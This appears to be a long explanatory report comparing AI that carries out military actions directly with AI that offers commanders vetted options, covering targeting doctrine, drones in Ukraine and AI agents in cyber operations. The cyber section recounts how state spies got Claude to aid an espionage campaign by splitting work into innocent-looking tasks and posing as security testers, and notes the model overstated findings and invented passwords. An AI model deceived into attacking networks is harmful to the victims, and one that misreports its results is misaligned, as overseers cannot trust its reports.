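# AI That Carries Out Military Actions Directly and AI That Offers Commanders Vetted Options

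## The two arrangements and how they differ

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance, pick out targets, draw up plans and, in some weapons, attack. A force can connect such a system to its operations in two main ways. Under direct execution, the AI starts an action without a human first approving that particular action. Under option-list approval, the AI presents a commander with a few checked plans, and no action begins until a human with authority picks one. Some writers favour a third arrangement, preset limits, in which a commander sets limits on targets, area, time and effects beforehand and the AI may act within them. The choice among the three is a question of command and control (C2), meaning the authority, people and systems through which a commander directs forces.

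### One attack, handled both ways

In an invented case, twelve small drones fly towards an air base at 30 metres a second. Radar detects them four kilometres out, a little over two minutes before they arrive. Meanwhile, an intruder using a technician's stolen password is moving through the base's computer network towards the machines that supply the air-defence crew's radar picture. The base has an AI system that receives both the radar tracks and the network logs. It can also launch interceptors and send commands over the network if it has the right permissions.

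Under direct execution, the system classes the twelve tracks as hostile, assigns an interceptor to each and sends the launch orders within seconds. At the same time, it disables the stolen account, isolates the infected machines and wipes the rented server abroad that the intruder is working through. The duty officer made her decision earlier in the evening, when she switched the system to automatic, and now she watches a screen. If the system announces each launch a few seconds ahead, she has a veto window, during which she can still cancel it. Otherwise, she learns of the launches as they happen.

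Under option-list approval, the same software does the same sensing, then puts three courses of action (COAs) on the officer's screen. A COA is a possible plan stating which forces do what, where, when and for what purpose. One plan would jam the drones' radio links and cut off the infected machines. Another would launch the interceptors but leave the intruder connected to a decoy, so that analysts can watch him. The third and most aggressive would launch the interceptors and wipe the server. Each plan has already gone through vetting, a check for feasibility, legality, expected civilian harm and conflict with other operations (a friendly helicopter due to land, say, or an intelligence unit already listening on that server). The officer picks one, changes it or rejects all three. The software doesn't act until she decides, so if she is away from her desk, the drones continue to approach.

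The two arrangements differ in when the last human decision is made and what it covers. With an option list, that decision comes shortly before the launch and concerns these twelve tracks, whereas with direct execution it was made hours earlier and covered whatever might turn up that night. The action becomes irrevocable at the same physical point in both. An interceptor that accepts no commands in flight can't be recalled after launch, and the server's data are gone once the wipe has run. Cutting off a computer can be undone, since a technician can reconnect it in the morning.

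The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended American warships since 1980, normally runs under direct human control, but its operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats come in than a person can track. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also describes a hypothetical air-to-air missile that would search for its target with its own sensors after launch, when nobody could overrule it. In both examples, a human authorises the use of force but does not approve the particular target at the last moment.

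### From detection to effect

"Kill chain" is soldiers' term for the sequence from spotting a target to checking the damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means confirming what the thing is and exactly where it is, and "target" means deciding what to do about it. The table groups fix and track together as identification and shows where a human can be involved in each arrangement.

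| Step | What happens | Human's place under direct execution | Human's place under option-list approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect a possible target | Sets priorities and search areas beforehand | Sets priorities and search areas beforehand |
| Identify (fix, track) | Sensors confirm identity and position and keep following | May watch and correct | Can question the identification before choosing |
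| Decide (target) | The force settles the desired effect and the means, and checks restrictions | Absent for this particular act, having authorised the system earlier | Picks, changes or rejects an option |
| Act (engage) | The order goes out and the weapon or code is released | Can cancel during the veto window, if there is one | Can cancel until release |
| Assess | Sensors compare the result with the intended effect | Reviews the result and can switch the system off | Reviews the result and can ask for new options |

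People do most of their work in the decision step. Air Force staff review likely collateral damage, the law of war, the no-strike list and the measures that prevent friendly fire. They match available aircraft and weapons to the effect they want, draw up options and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements, and that staff can shorten it by working on it in parallel with the others. Identification comes up again in the engage step, when someone confirms that the target is hostile before the order goes to the weapon's operator.

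Even without AI, commanders can approve strikes well in advance. For planned strikes, Air Force staff work 72 to 96 hours ahead, and once the senior commander has approved the missions, the crews hold the authority to engage. Unexpected targets go through the same steps faster, sometimes within minutes, and the commander can delegate the authority to engage to whoever best understands the situation. An armed drone that spots a target itself may find and fix it almost at once, and its crew may be able to attack without a lengthy approval process.

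Standing guidance shapes all of these steps. Rules of engagement are orders stating when and how military units may use force. At the invented base, they might let the crew shoot at any uncrewed aircraft inside the perimeter but require the commander's approval to shoot at anything with a person aboard. Commander's intent is a short statement of purpose and desired end state, such as keeping the runway open until the transport aircraft have left. It guides subordinates when their orders don't cover a situation. A lieutenant who knows that intent and is running short of interceptors will let a drone hit an empty hangar and save the last interceptor to defend the runway. Under direct execution, someone has to put both the rules and the intent into a form that software can apply.

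### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually describe the human's place in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a human must approve each action, so option-list approval always has a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a human watches and can stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of "out of the loop" in which the system selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction". Direct execution covers the last two cases, and the officer at the base is on the loop only if her veto window is long enough to use.

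Reports of weapons operating with no human in or on the loop have come from Ukraine this year, though none has been firmly confirmed. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a Ukrainian drone developer's account of ten drones that lost their communications link, then used onboard software to find and attack Russian soldiers. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself.

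Speakers use these terms differently, so it helps to check what each one means by them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs a US Air Force team working on battle management, told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that "on the loop" describes a set-up in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the human "will then just make some final decisions". By the definitions above, that human is in the loop, because nothing happens without her decision. Ohlund uses "in the loop" to mean that the human also helps build the decision.

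Whether a human is "in the loop" also depends on which decisions the loop includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and works out the intercept. A human is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop the loop terms for such weapons because they imply a continuous human watch that even ordinary guided missiles do not have. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, instead adds a term for a human "near the loop", who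 keeps influencing how the machine frames a problem, what thresholds it applies and what intent it serves.

### Four functions under one name

The phrase "AI in command" can refer to at least four functions: sensing, recommending, choosing and executing. A force can automate any one of them and leave the next to people. A decision-support system covers the first two, because it is software that analyses data and recommends but does not itself act. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that these included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, and that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in total.

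In Ukraine, a typical strike by one small drone on one target divides the functions among three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. Software that steers the drone through its last few hundred metres replaces part of the pilot's work but none of the commander's.

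The CSIS paper also separates autonomy in the drone from autonomy in the software that directs many drones at once. That software merges sensor feeds, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks. Either kind of autonomy can be present without the other. A munition may steer itself towards a vehicle that a human selected, or a human pilot may fly a drone towards a vehicle that a program at headquarters selected. Anyone who looks only at the drone will think the first case is more automated, although in the second a machine made the most important choice, which is the choice of target.

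The US Air Force has divided the work further. SIGNAL Media reports that Ohlund's team has a model that maps more than 50 decision points in command and control, so that planners can consider whether a human, a machine or both should handle each one. In option-list approval, which is one such division, the machine senses and recommends, the human chooses, and the machine may well carry out the choice. At the base, for example, the officer picks the second plan but does not aim the twelve interceptors by hand.

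AI agents make the functions harder to separate. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, and the same agent can gather data, write a plan and carry it out. The defence contractor Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which agents would plan, test and execute multi-step actions as well as propose courses of action to commanders. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds it unclear which of the Pentagon's categories such a use would fall into. Changing an agent's permissions may be enough to move it from proposing options for approval to executing actions directly.

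### Cyber operations and drone strikes

The kill chain also covers attacks without explosives, such as information and space operations. But the two halves of the attack on the base differ in nearly everything that affects approval, and the American military manages them separately. It tasks most cyber forces through a separate order, outside the daily order for aircraft. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, annotated in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), does not apply to cyberspace capabilities.

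Speed is the most obvious difference. The crew can work out when a drone will arrive, but a network's defender seldom knows how much time is left. Commands cross the network in a fraction of a second, and an intruder may need ten minutes or ten weeks to reach his target.

An offensive cyber operation that ends with one command often begins months earlier. Operators have to find a weakness, get into the network, map it, and build and test a tool that suits the target's particular equipment. A routine software update can undo this work overnight. The AI at the base can wipe the intruder's server in seconds only if someone has already obtained a way in. The need for preparation blurs the line between the two arrangements, because breaking into a foreign network to look around is itself an operation. An AI agent assigned to prepare options may have already broken into a network before the commander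 sees any list.

A drone strike usually leaves wreckage and often video, while the effects of a cyber operation can stay hidden from the victim and are sometimes unclear to the attacker. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Such concealment makes the assess step harder and gives a supervisor on the loop less to look at.

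Unlike lethal strikes, many cyber actions are reversible. An administrator can restore an account, and a victim with good backups can rebuild a wiped disk. But code can spread beyond its target. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, crippled companies far outside the country, including the shipping firm Maersk, and no command from its makers could have undone the damage.

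The risk to life depends as much on the target as on the method. Shooting down drones over open ground endangers few people, while a drone strike on a truck may kill everyone in it. Cyber operations seldom kill anyone directly, although one that shuts down a hospital or power grid might.

### Three positions and four questions

Advocates of direct execution argue that some attacks leave no time for approval, and that a force that waits for it will lose to one that does not. Advocates of option-list approval argue that software should search, calculate and check, while a human with authority still picks each action. Advocates of preset limits argue that commanders should use their judgement in advance to set the limits within which the AI may act without asking.

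The differences between the two arrangements raise four questions. How long does approval take, compared with the time the enemy allows? How often do commanders catch a bad option, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking? Does an AI system stay within its orders when nobody reviews each act, and does it escalate? Who holds the authority to use force, and who answers for the result, when software takes the last step?

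## The case for letting AI act without waiting for approval

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the American armed forces' official procedures for deciding what to fire at. The document is unclassified but unpublished. Bloomberg News reviewed the changes, and NDTV carried its report in June. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the drafters anticipate a shift from the present practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be direct execution with a human on the loop. The drafters also write that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

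The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It says that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't contain those guidelines. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. By that account, the new chapter describes what the Pentagon may do in the future rather than what it does now.

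"Human monitoring" also requires a person to watch the system. KJZZ reports that when the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Not all ten projects are weapons, but monitoring matters more for a system that acts first and relies on a supervisor to stop it.

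The Pentagon also wants to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Neither step commits the Pentagon to letting AI carry out military actions directly, since an uncrewed drone can still have a pilot on the ground and a commander who approves each attack.

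The drafters give two reasons, speed and rivalry. Advocates of letting AI act directly add that attackers now come in numbers too large for any staff to review, and that jamming cuts the link between a weapon and the person who is supposed to approve its attack.

### Attacks that arrive before anyone can review them

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued on a podcast in March 2026 that some attacks may leave too little time for human approval. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* recounts two of his examples. In the first, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. He said a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at, and an automatic shot would carry little risk because it would happen in space against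 something "that's trying to get you". In the second, a laser automatically shoots down drones at a base full of sleeping soldiers, and he asked who could oppose that.

Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that a space-based interceptor would aim to hit the missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. After that, the defender has to tell the real threats from the false ones. The interceptor is part of Golden Dome, a missile defence that the United States has yet to build, so the 90 seconds is a requirement for a future weapon.

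Michael was describing these cases to explain a quarrel with Anthropic, the AI company whose model Claude the Pentagon was using on its classified networks. Anthropic would not let its technology power fully autonomous weapons because, it said, today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough". By Michael's account, the company offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm, but he rejected case-by-case exceptions because he could not predict every use the military might need over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his version. If he is right, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the permission should extend to every lawful use, and barely about fast defence against missiles and drones. The 90-second example is therefore of little help in settling their main disagreement.

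An opinion contributor to The Cipher Brief makes the argument more generally. Officers often describe fighting as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a human decides, the whole cycle runs at human speed. An opponent who lets AI decide as well will complete many cycles in the time the first side takes to complete one. The contributor adds that a reviewer who can't really check the AI's work makes matters worse, because the review adds delay without adding safety.

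The contributor thinks the case is strongest in cyber defence. AI tools now find weaknesses in software and write the repairs, which then wait for human review. According to an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, the average time between the public disclosure of a weakness and the first observed attack on it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection for 2028 is one minute. This is the time a defender has to install a repair, not the time an intruder needs to move once inside. A person can review an urgent repair in a day but not in a minute, though the one-minute projection is extrapolated from a handful of points.

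The same contributor concedes that nobody yet has the test evidence to justify trusting most of the autonomous systems now in use or under consideration, and that a force should treat reversible acts differently from irreversible ones. Repairing a weakness on an isolated computer, for example, should not need the same approval as a lethal strike.

### Automatic air and missile defence

Navies accepted decades ago that some threats arrive too fast for a person to approve each response. The Phalanx gun has its own radars, and in automatic mode it searches for incoming objects, uses their speed and course to identify threats to the ship, tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. Its range is about a mile, which an anti-ship missile flying near the speed of sound covers in five or six seconds. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea against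 a Houthi cruise missile that was about a mile away. A crew that had to discuss three options first would have had no time to use this last defence.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, first went to sea in 1983. It connects a ship's radar to its missiles. The crew can order each launch themselves, or they can enter criteria such as speed, height and direction and let the system fire on tracks that match. In its most automatic setting, it launches unless someone intervenes. Because the crew use their judgement to set the criteria, Aegis is as much an example of preset limits as of direct execution.

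Even people who want stricter rules for autonomous weapons would let some systems act without waiting for approval. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, proposes a law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with an exemption for time-critical defences.

The Phalanx is only a partial precedent for other uses. It can easily recognise a threat, because very few harmless things fly at a warship just above the waves at 300 metres a second. It defends a small space around its own ship, and its crew can switch it to automatic for the minutes when they need it. Its software follows fixed rules, which the navy can test against real targets. A drone looking for army trucks near a village has none of these advantages, because army trucks look like other trucks, which may have civilians in them. An AI agent in a foreign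 network has none of them either, because nobody on its own side has a full map of the network.

Automatic defences have made serious mistakes even in favourable conditions. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In 2003, crews of the Patriot, a highly automated land-based missile defence, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen.

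### Too many targets and a broken radio link

Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS. That is about 170 a day on average, though they arrive at uneven intervals. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Ukraine's frontline units are at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength and that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week. Humans still validate the targets found by Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment and can identify up to 12,000 items a week, or about one every 50 seconds.

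The same article uses these pressures to make a moral argument as well as a practical one. When hundreds of drones attack at once, more of the people under attack, including civilians, can die if a human must approve every interception than if a supervised system fires within a fraction of a second under rules set beforehand.

But a force that is short of staff doesn't always have to give up human approval. The Ukrainian company Aero Center is building an air-defence battery called ALITA, with 64 interceptor drones on 16 launch platforms. РБК-Украина's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, a Russian-language report based on one by Ars Technica, says that the interceptors would take off automatically when a threat appears and that two people would run the whole battery, which would cut staff by 70 to 80 percent. An operator would still give the final command to destroy each target.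 The company expected to have the battery ready in October 2026. Only combat or a very realistic trial could establish whether two people can give that command fast enough in a mass attack.

An attack that needs human approval also cannot go ahead if the human loses contact with the drone. An ordinary drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, which enemy jamming, a hill or distance can break. Most drones then crash or drift off course. Both sides in Ukraine have partly avoided this problem by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable cannot be jammed, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

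The jamming argument supports different degrees of autonomy depending on when the link fails. If a pilot has already picked out a vehicle on his screen and loses the picture in the last 500 metres, software that keeps following that vehicle completes a decision he made, and he loses only the chance to change his mind. If the link fails five kilometres earlier, nobody has seen a target, and the drone can attack only if its software chooses one. Jamming is a strong reason to use software that follows a target a human has chosen. It is a reason to let software choose the target only when the drone has to cross jammed ground before it can find anything, and when waiting or using another weapon would be worse.

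### How software turns a goal into a drone attack

Suppose a commander wants to stop supply trucks from using a certain road tonight. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, columnist Joey Gagnard describes an AI agent that analyses a commander's intent, works out and evaluates the smaller tasks it implies, and then carries out a sequence of actions across several platforms without further human prompting.

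In this case, software at headquarters would merge the available sensor feeds, identify which drones are free and divide the job among them. Two might watch the road, six might attack, and one might circle higher up to relay radio messages. Each drone would receive its order as structured data, with the boundaries of the search area, the start and finish times, a route and height that avoid friendly aircraft, and the types of object it may attack. The order would also include what to do if the link fails, such as return, wait or carry on. A commander who picks "carry on" has given up the power to approve what the drone does after the link fails, possibly without thinking of it that way.

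Once in the air, each drone steers itself. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone can navigate by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground. Recognition software assigns each object a likely type and a degree of confidence. When one drone finds a truck, it sends the position and type to the others so that they don't all attack the same vehicle. If the communications link is working, the software can prompt a human for approval before the final approach, which amounts to an option list with one item. Under direct execution, the drone attacks without requesting approval.

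### What Ukraine and Russia use now

Parts of this chain are in daily use in Ukraine. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine. The Ukrainian army's Delta software merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' phone messages, and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way. Most systems still have an operator in or on the loop and use autonomy to finish an approach, fly through jamming or avoid collisions.

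The clearest Ukrainian example of direct execution is the Octopus, an interceptor designed to find and destroy Russian drones in mid-air without a human approving each interception. Its targets carry no people, and Ukrainian crews use it over their own territory, so it is closer to the Phalanx than to a weapon that hunts soldiers. *Human vs. Machine* gives no figure for how many interceptions it has made without approval. The makers of ALITA plan to have an operator give the final command because, they say, Ukrainian law requires it even against drones. That is hard to reconcile with the Octopus, so either the law has exceptions or one of the two descriptions is wrong.

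The evidence for drones that choose human targets is much thinner. The account of ten Ukrainian drones killing Russian soldiers on their own comes from the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who described the test at a press event in June 2026, two years after it took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report that relays New Scientist's story, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they attacked whatever their recognition software found in the area. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

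There is no recording of the attack itself, and according to РБК-Украина, Kokhanovskyy's present company had no part in it. He says nobody used the technology more widely because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Officials are talking to manufacturers about relaxing the ban, he says. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment was not involved, told New Scientist that his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, thinks that, ethics aside, human control is more effective than such drones at this stage of the war.

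Russia may have gone further, but the sources conflict. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself from take-off to attack, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The drone found without an antenna in Zaporizhzhia doesn't settle the matter either. It could not have received a last-minute approval, but Russia's ordinary long-range drones also fly unsteered to coordinates a human entered before launch. The camera and Nvidia chip suggest that this drone could do more than that, but they don't establish that its software chose whom to kill.

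### AI agents in cyber operations

In a cyber operation, an AI agent can do the work that headquarters software and drones divide between them in a strike. A human gives it a goal, a set of tools and access to certain machines. The agent chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the agent uses the result to choose the next action. This continues until it reaches the goal, uses up its budget or reaches a step it isn't permitted to take. At the air base in the earlier example, an administrator could let the agent read every log but change nothing. Or she could let it disconnect office laptops immediately but require it to ask before acting on the machines that supply the radar picture.

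In cyber defence, the natural candidate for action without approval is containment, which means isolating an infected machine or disabling a stolen account. The agent works on its own side's network, and if it isolates a laptop by mistake, someone loses an hour's work. Isolating the radar computers by mistake would be far worse, because it would leave the air-defence crew without radar, as the intruder intended.

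In offensive operations, the agent acts inside someone else's network. Humans choose the target network and the goal, such as copying certain files or shutting down a system, and decide at which stages the agent must stop and report. If they set none, the agent acts on its own judgement from reconnaissance to the final effect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how far an agent can get in this way. Fully taking over its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full takeover. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second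 simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

A month later, a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. Within a few weeks, the best model's success rate had doubled on a task that no AI had finished before April.

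These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent started with access to them. It also faced no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas an intruder in a military network might be removed after the first one. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. A criminal who can try ten companies may be content to succeed at six, but a commander whose plan depends on disabling one particular air-defence network at 3 a.m. has a four-in-ten chance of failure, even on the easy version of the problem. AISI ran the test without a human approving any of the steps, so the results don't show whether approval would have helped or hindered the agent.

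A cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 provides some evidence on that point. A group of spies, which Anthropic named GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state, used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself and often made several requests a second at the peak. The spies got the AI to cooperate by breaking the operation into tasks that looked innocent and by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

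Anthropic estimates that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and made the final choice of what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In another, which ended with the theft of a database, the AI worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes.

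Anthropic calls this the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention, and within each stage Claude did act without waiting for approval. Between stages, however, the spies used something close to option-list approval. Claude wrote up its findings and recommendations, and a human approved them or redirected the work. The spies had good reason to check, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. They kept a human at the most important points even though they had no legal department requiring it, and the approvals took only minutes out of hours of work.

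All the figures in this case come from Anthropic, which could see what its own model did but not what the spies did elsewhere. Spies can usually wait ten minutes, so their example doesn't show that approval is feasible within Michael's 90 seconds. But it does weaken the claim that an offensive cyber operation must skip approval to be fast.

### What a rival might do first

The argument from rivalry depends on evidence about the enemy, which for American advocates is mainly China. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* claims that China's armed forces are "already moving in that direction" by building AI into command, sensing and targeting. Scale AI sells such systems to the Pentagon, so it benefits if the Pentagon believes this. The description would also fit an army that uses AI to draw up options and leaves every decision to its officers. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief claims that adversaries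 are approaching machine speed faster than the United States, but on whether they will remove humans from decisions, it says only that they "may not accept the same ceiling".

Michael told the senators in May that Chinese developers copy American models cheaply by training on their output, a method called distillation, and strip out the safeguards. He also said the United States is six to twelve months ahead. That lead makes it less urgent to drop the approval requirement to keep up, although a country with weaker models could still be the first to let them fire without approval.

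Chinese public statements on military AI are mixed. The government declared in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2017, the American analyst Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* that some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, an argument American advocates also make. At United Nations talks in 2018, however, China's diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Their definition covered little that anyone was building, because it included only weapons that were impossible to stop once started and could go on evolving by themselves. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

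These statements are good evidence that the PLA takes machine-speed warfare seriously. They don't show whether its commanders would let an AI attack without approval, and a government that had decided to allow this would have little reason to announce it. The GTG-1002 operation is evidence of actual conduct. In it, a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state gave most of the work to an AI but kept the main decisions for humans. However, this was spying rather than war, and the group may have kept those decisions only because the AI was unreliable. The evidence that a rival has already begun to drop approval is stronger for Russia, because of the V2U and the drone in Zaporizhzhia, than for China.

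If both sides reason this way, each gives the other evidence for its reasoning. Gagnard, who is enthusiastic about AI agents in military planning, warns that when one side's AI reacts to the other's, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. He would like the next major arms treaty to focus on verifying that each side keeps a human on the loop rather than on the number of warheads.

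## The case for putting vetted options to a commander

The Pentagon's revised doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions, but Agent Network, the system it announced in June 2026, leaves every targeting decision to a commander. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon is developing it with its Pacific, Southern and European commands and the software companies Palantir and Lumbra.

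The case for offering commanders vetted options is that staff work causes most of the delay in planning, and software can speed up that work while commanders still make the decisions that depend on purpose, proportion and politics.

### What the commander's choice adds

A program can estimate that a plan to take a hill has an 80 percent chance of success and that two soldiers will die. It can't determine whether the hill is worth two lives, because that depends on what the war is for. The law of war requires a similar judgement, since it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to weigh one against the other. Political circumstances can also change faster than the data. A lawful and useful strike may wreck a ceasefire that diplomats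 hope to sign the next day.

The commander can also refuse every option, so a false radar track or a badly written plan does damage only if both the software's checks and the commander miss it. This protection is weak if automation bias leads commanders to approve whatever the software ranks first.

Suppose a staff takes six hours to prepare a plan and the commander takes ten minutes to decide on it. If software cuts the six hours to one minute, the whole process falls from 370 minutes to 11, with the commander still deciding. Removing the commander's decision would save another ten minutes, less than 3 percent of the original time. An advocate of direct execution can reply that those ten minutes are now nine-tenths of what remains. Both calculations are right, but whether the ten minutes matter depends on the target. The commander has time to decide on striking a fuel depot that will still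 be there in 11 minutes, but not on intercepting a missile that will arrive in two.

Some evidence suggests that the savings in staff work are large. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) reports that brigades using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq War with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. A force can make that saving and still have a person approve each strike.

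Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, would require human approval (a human in the loop) for ambiguous operations, such as fighting in cities, where software is likely to misidentify people and objects. For missile defence, he accepts a human on the loop, who supervises without approving each action. An advocate of option lists can likewise concede Emil Michael's example of the 90-second missile and still insist on approval for most of what armed forces do.

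### From a commander's intent to an order

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) present an unusually full design for software that produces options. Their proposed system starts by reading the order from the next headquarters up. Because such an order is a text with standard headings, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can extract the task, purpose and constraints. The model also has to infer tasks that the order leaves out. A battalion ordered to take a hill, for example, may first have to secure the road to it. Park and colleagues want more precision in this step than in any other, because a mistake in reading the order can spoil every plan that follows.

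The software then maps the terrain, the weather and the enemy. It uses solid lines for enemy units that sensors have found and dashed lines for those whose positions a generative model has estimated. The model bases its estimates on the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills. A commander who sees only the finished options can't tell how much of a plan depends on estimated positions.

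Once the map is complete, the software would generate many different candidate plans from the possible routes, the available weapons and the enemy's positions. In the researchers' example, a battalion must secure Hill 500 and Route 1. Two enemy companies and a platoon hold the forward area, with most of another company behind them. The ridges run across the battalion's path and help the defenders, while the road runs in the battalion's direction.

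It would then simulate each plan in a wargame against the enemy's most likely plan. This gives little information about how each plan would fare if the enemy did something else, so American staffs usually also consider the enemy's most dangerous plan.

Filtering removes plans that can't work and plans the force isn't allowed to carry out. Whether a plan can work depends largely on fuel, range, ammunition and time, which software handles well. Software can also check a target's coordinates against a no-strike list of hospitals and schools. Expected civilian harm is harder to estimate, because it depends on who is in a building at a particular hour, and the data may be weeks old. Park and colleagues' software would note hospitals and heritage sites when it maps the area, but the criteria they name for comparing plans are chance of success, expected damage and reliability. A force that adopted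 their design would have to add its own checks for legality and civilian harm.

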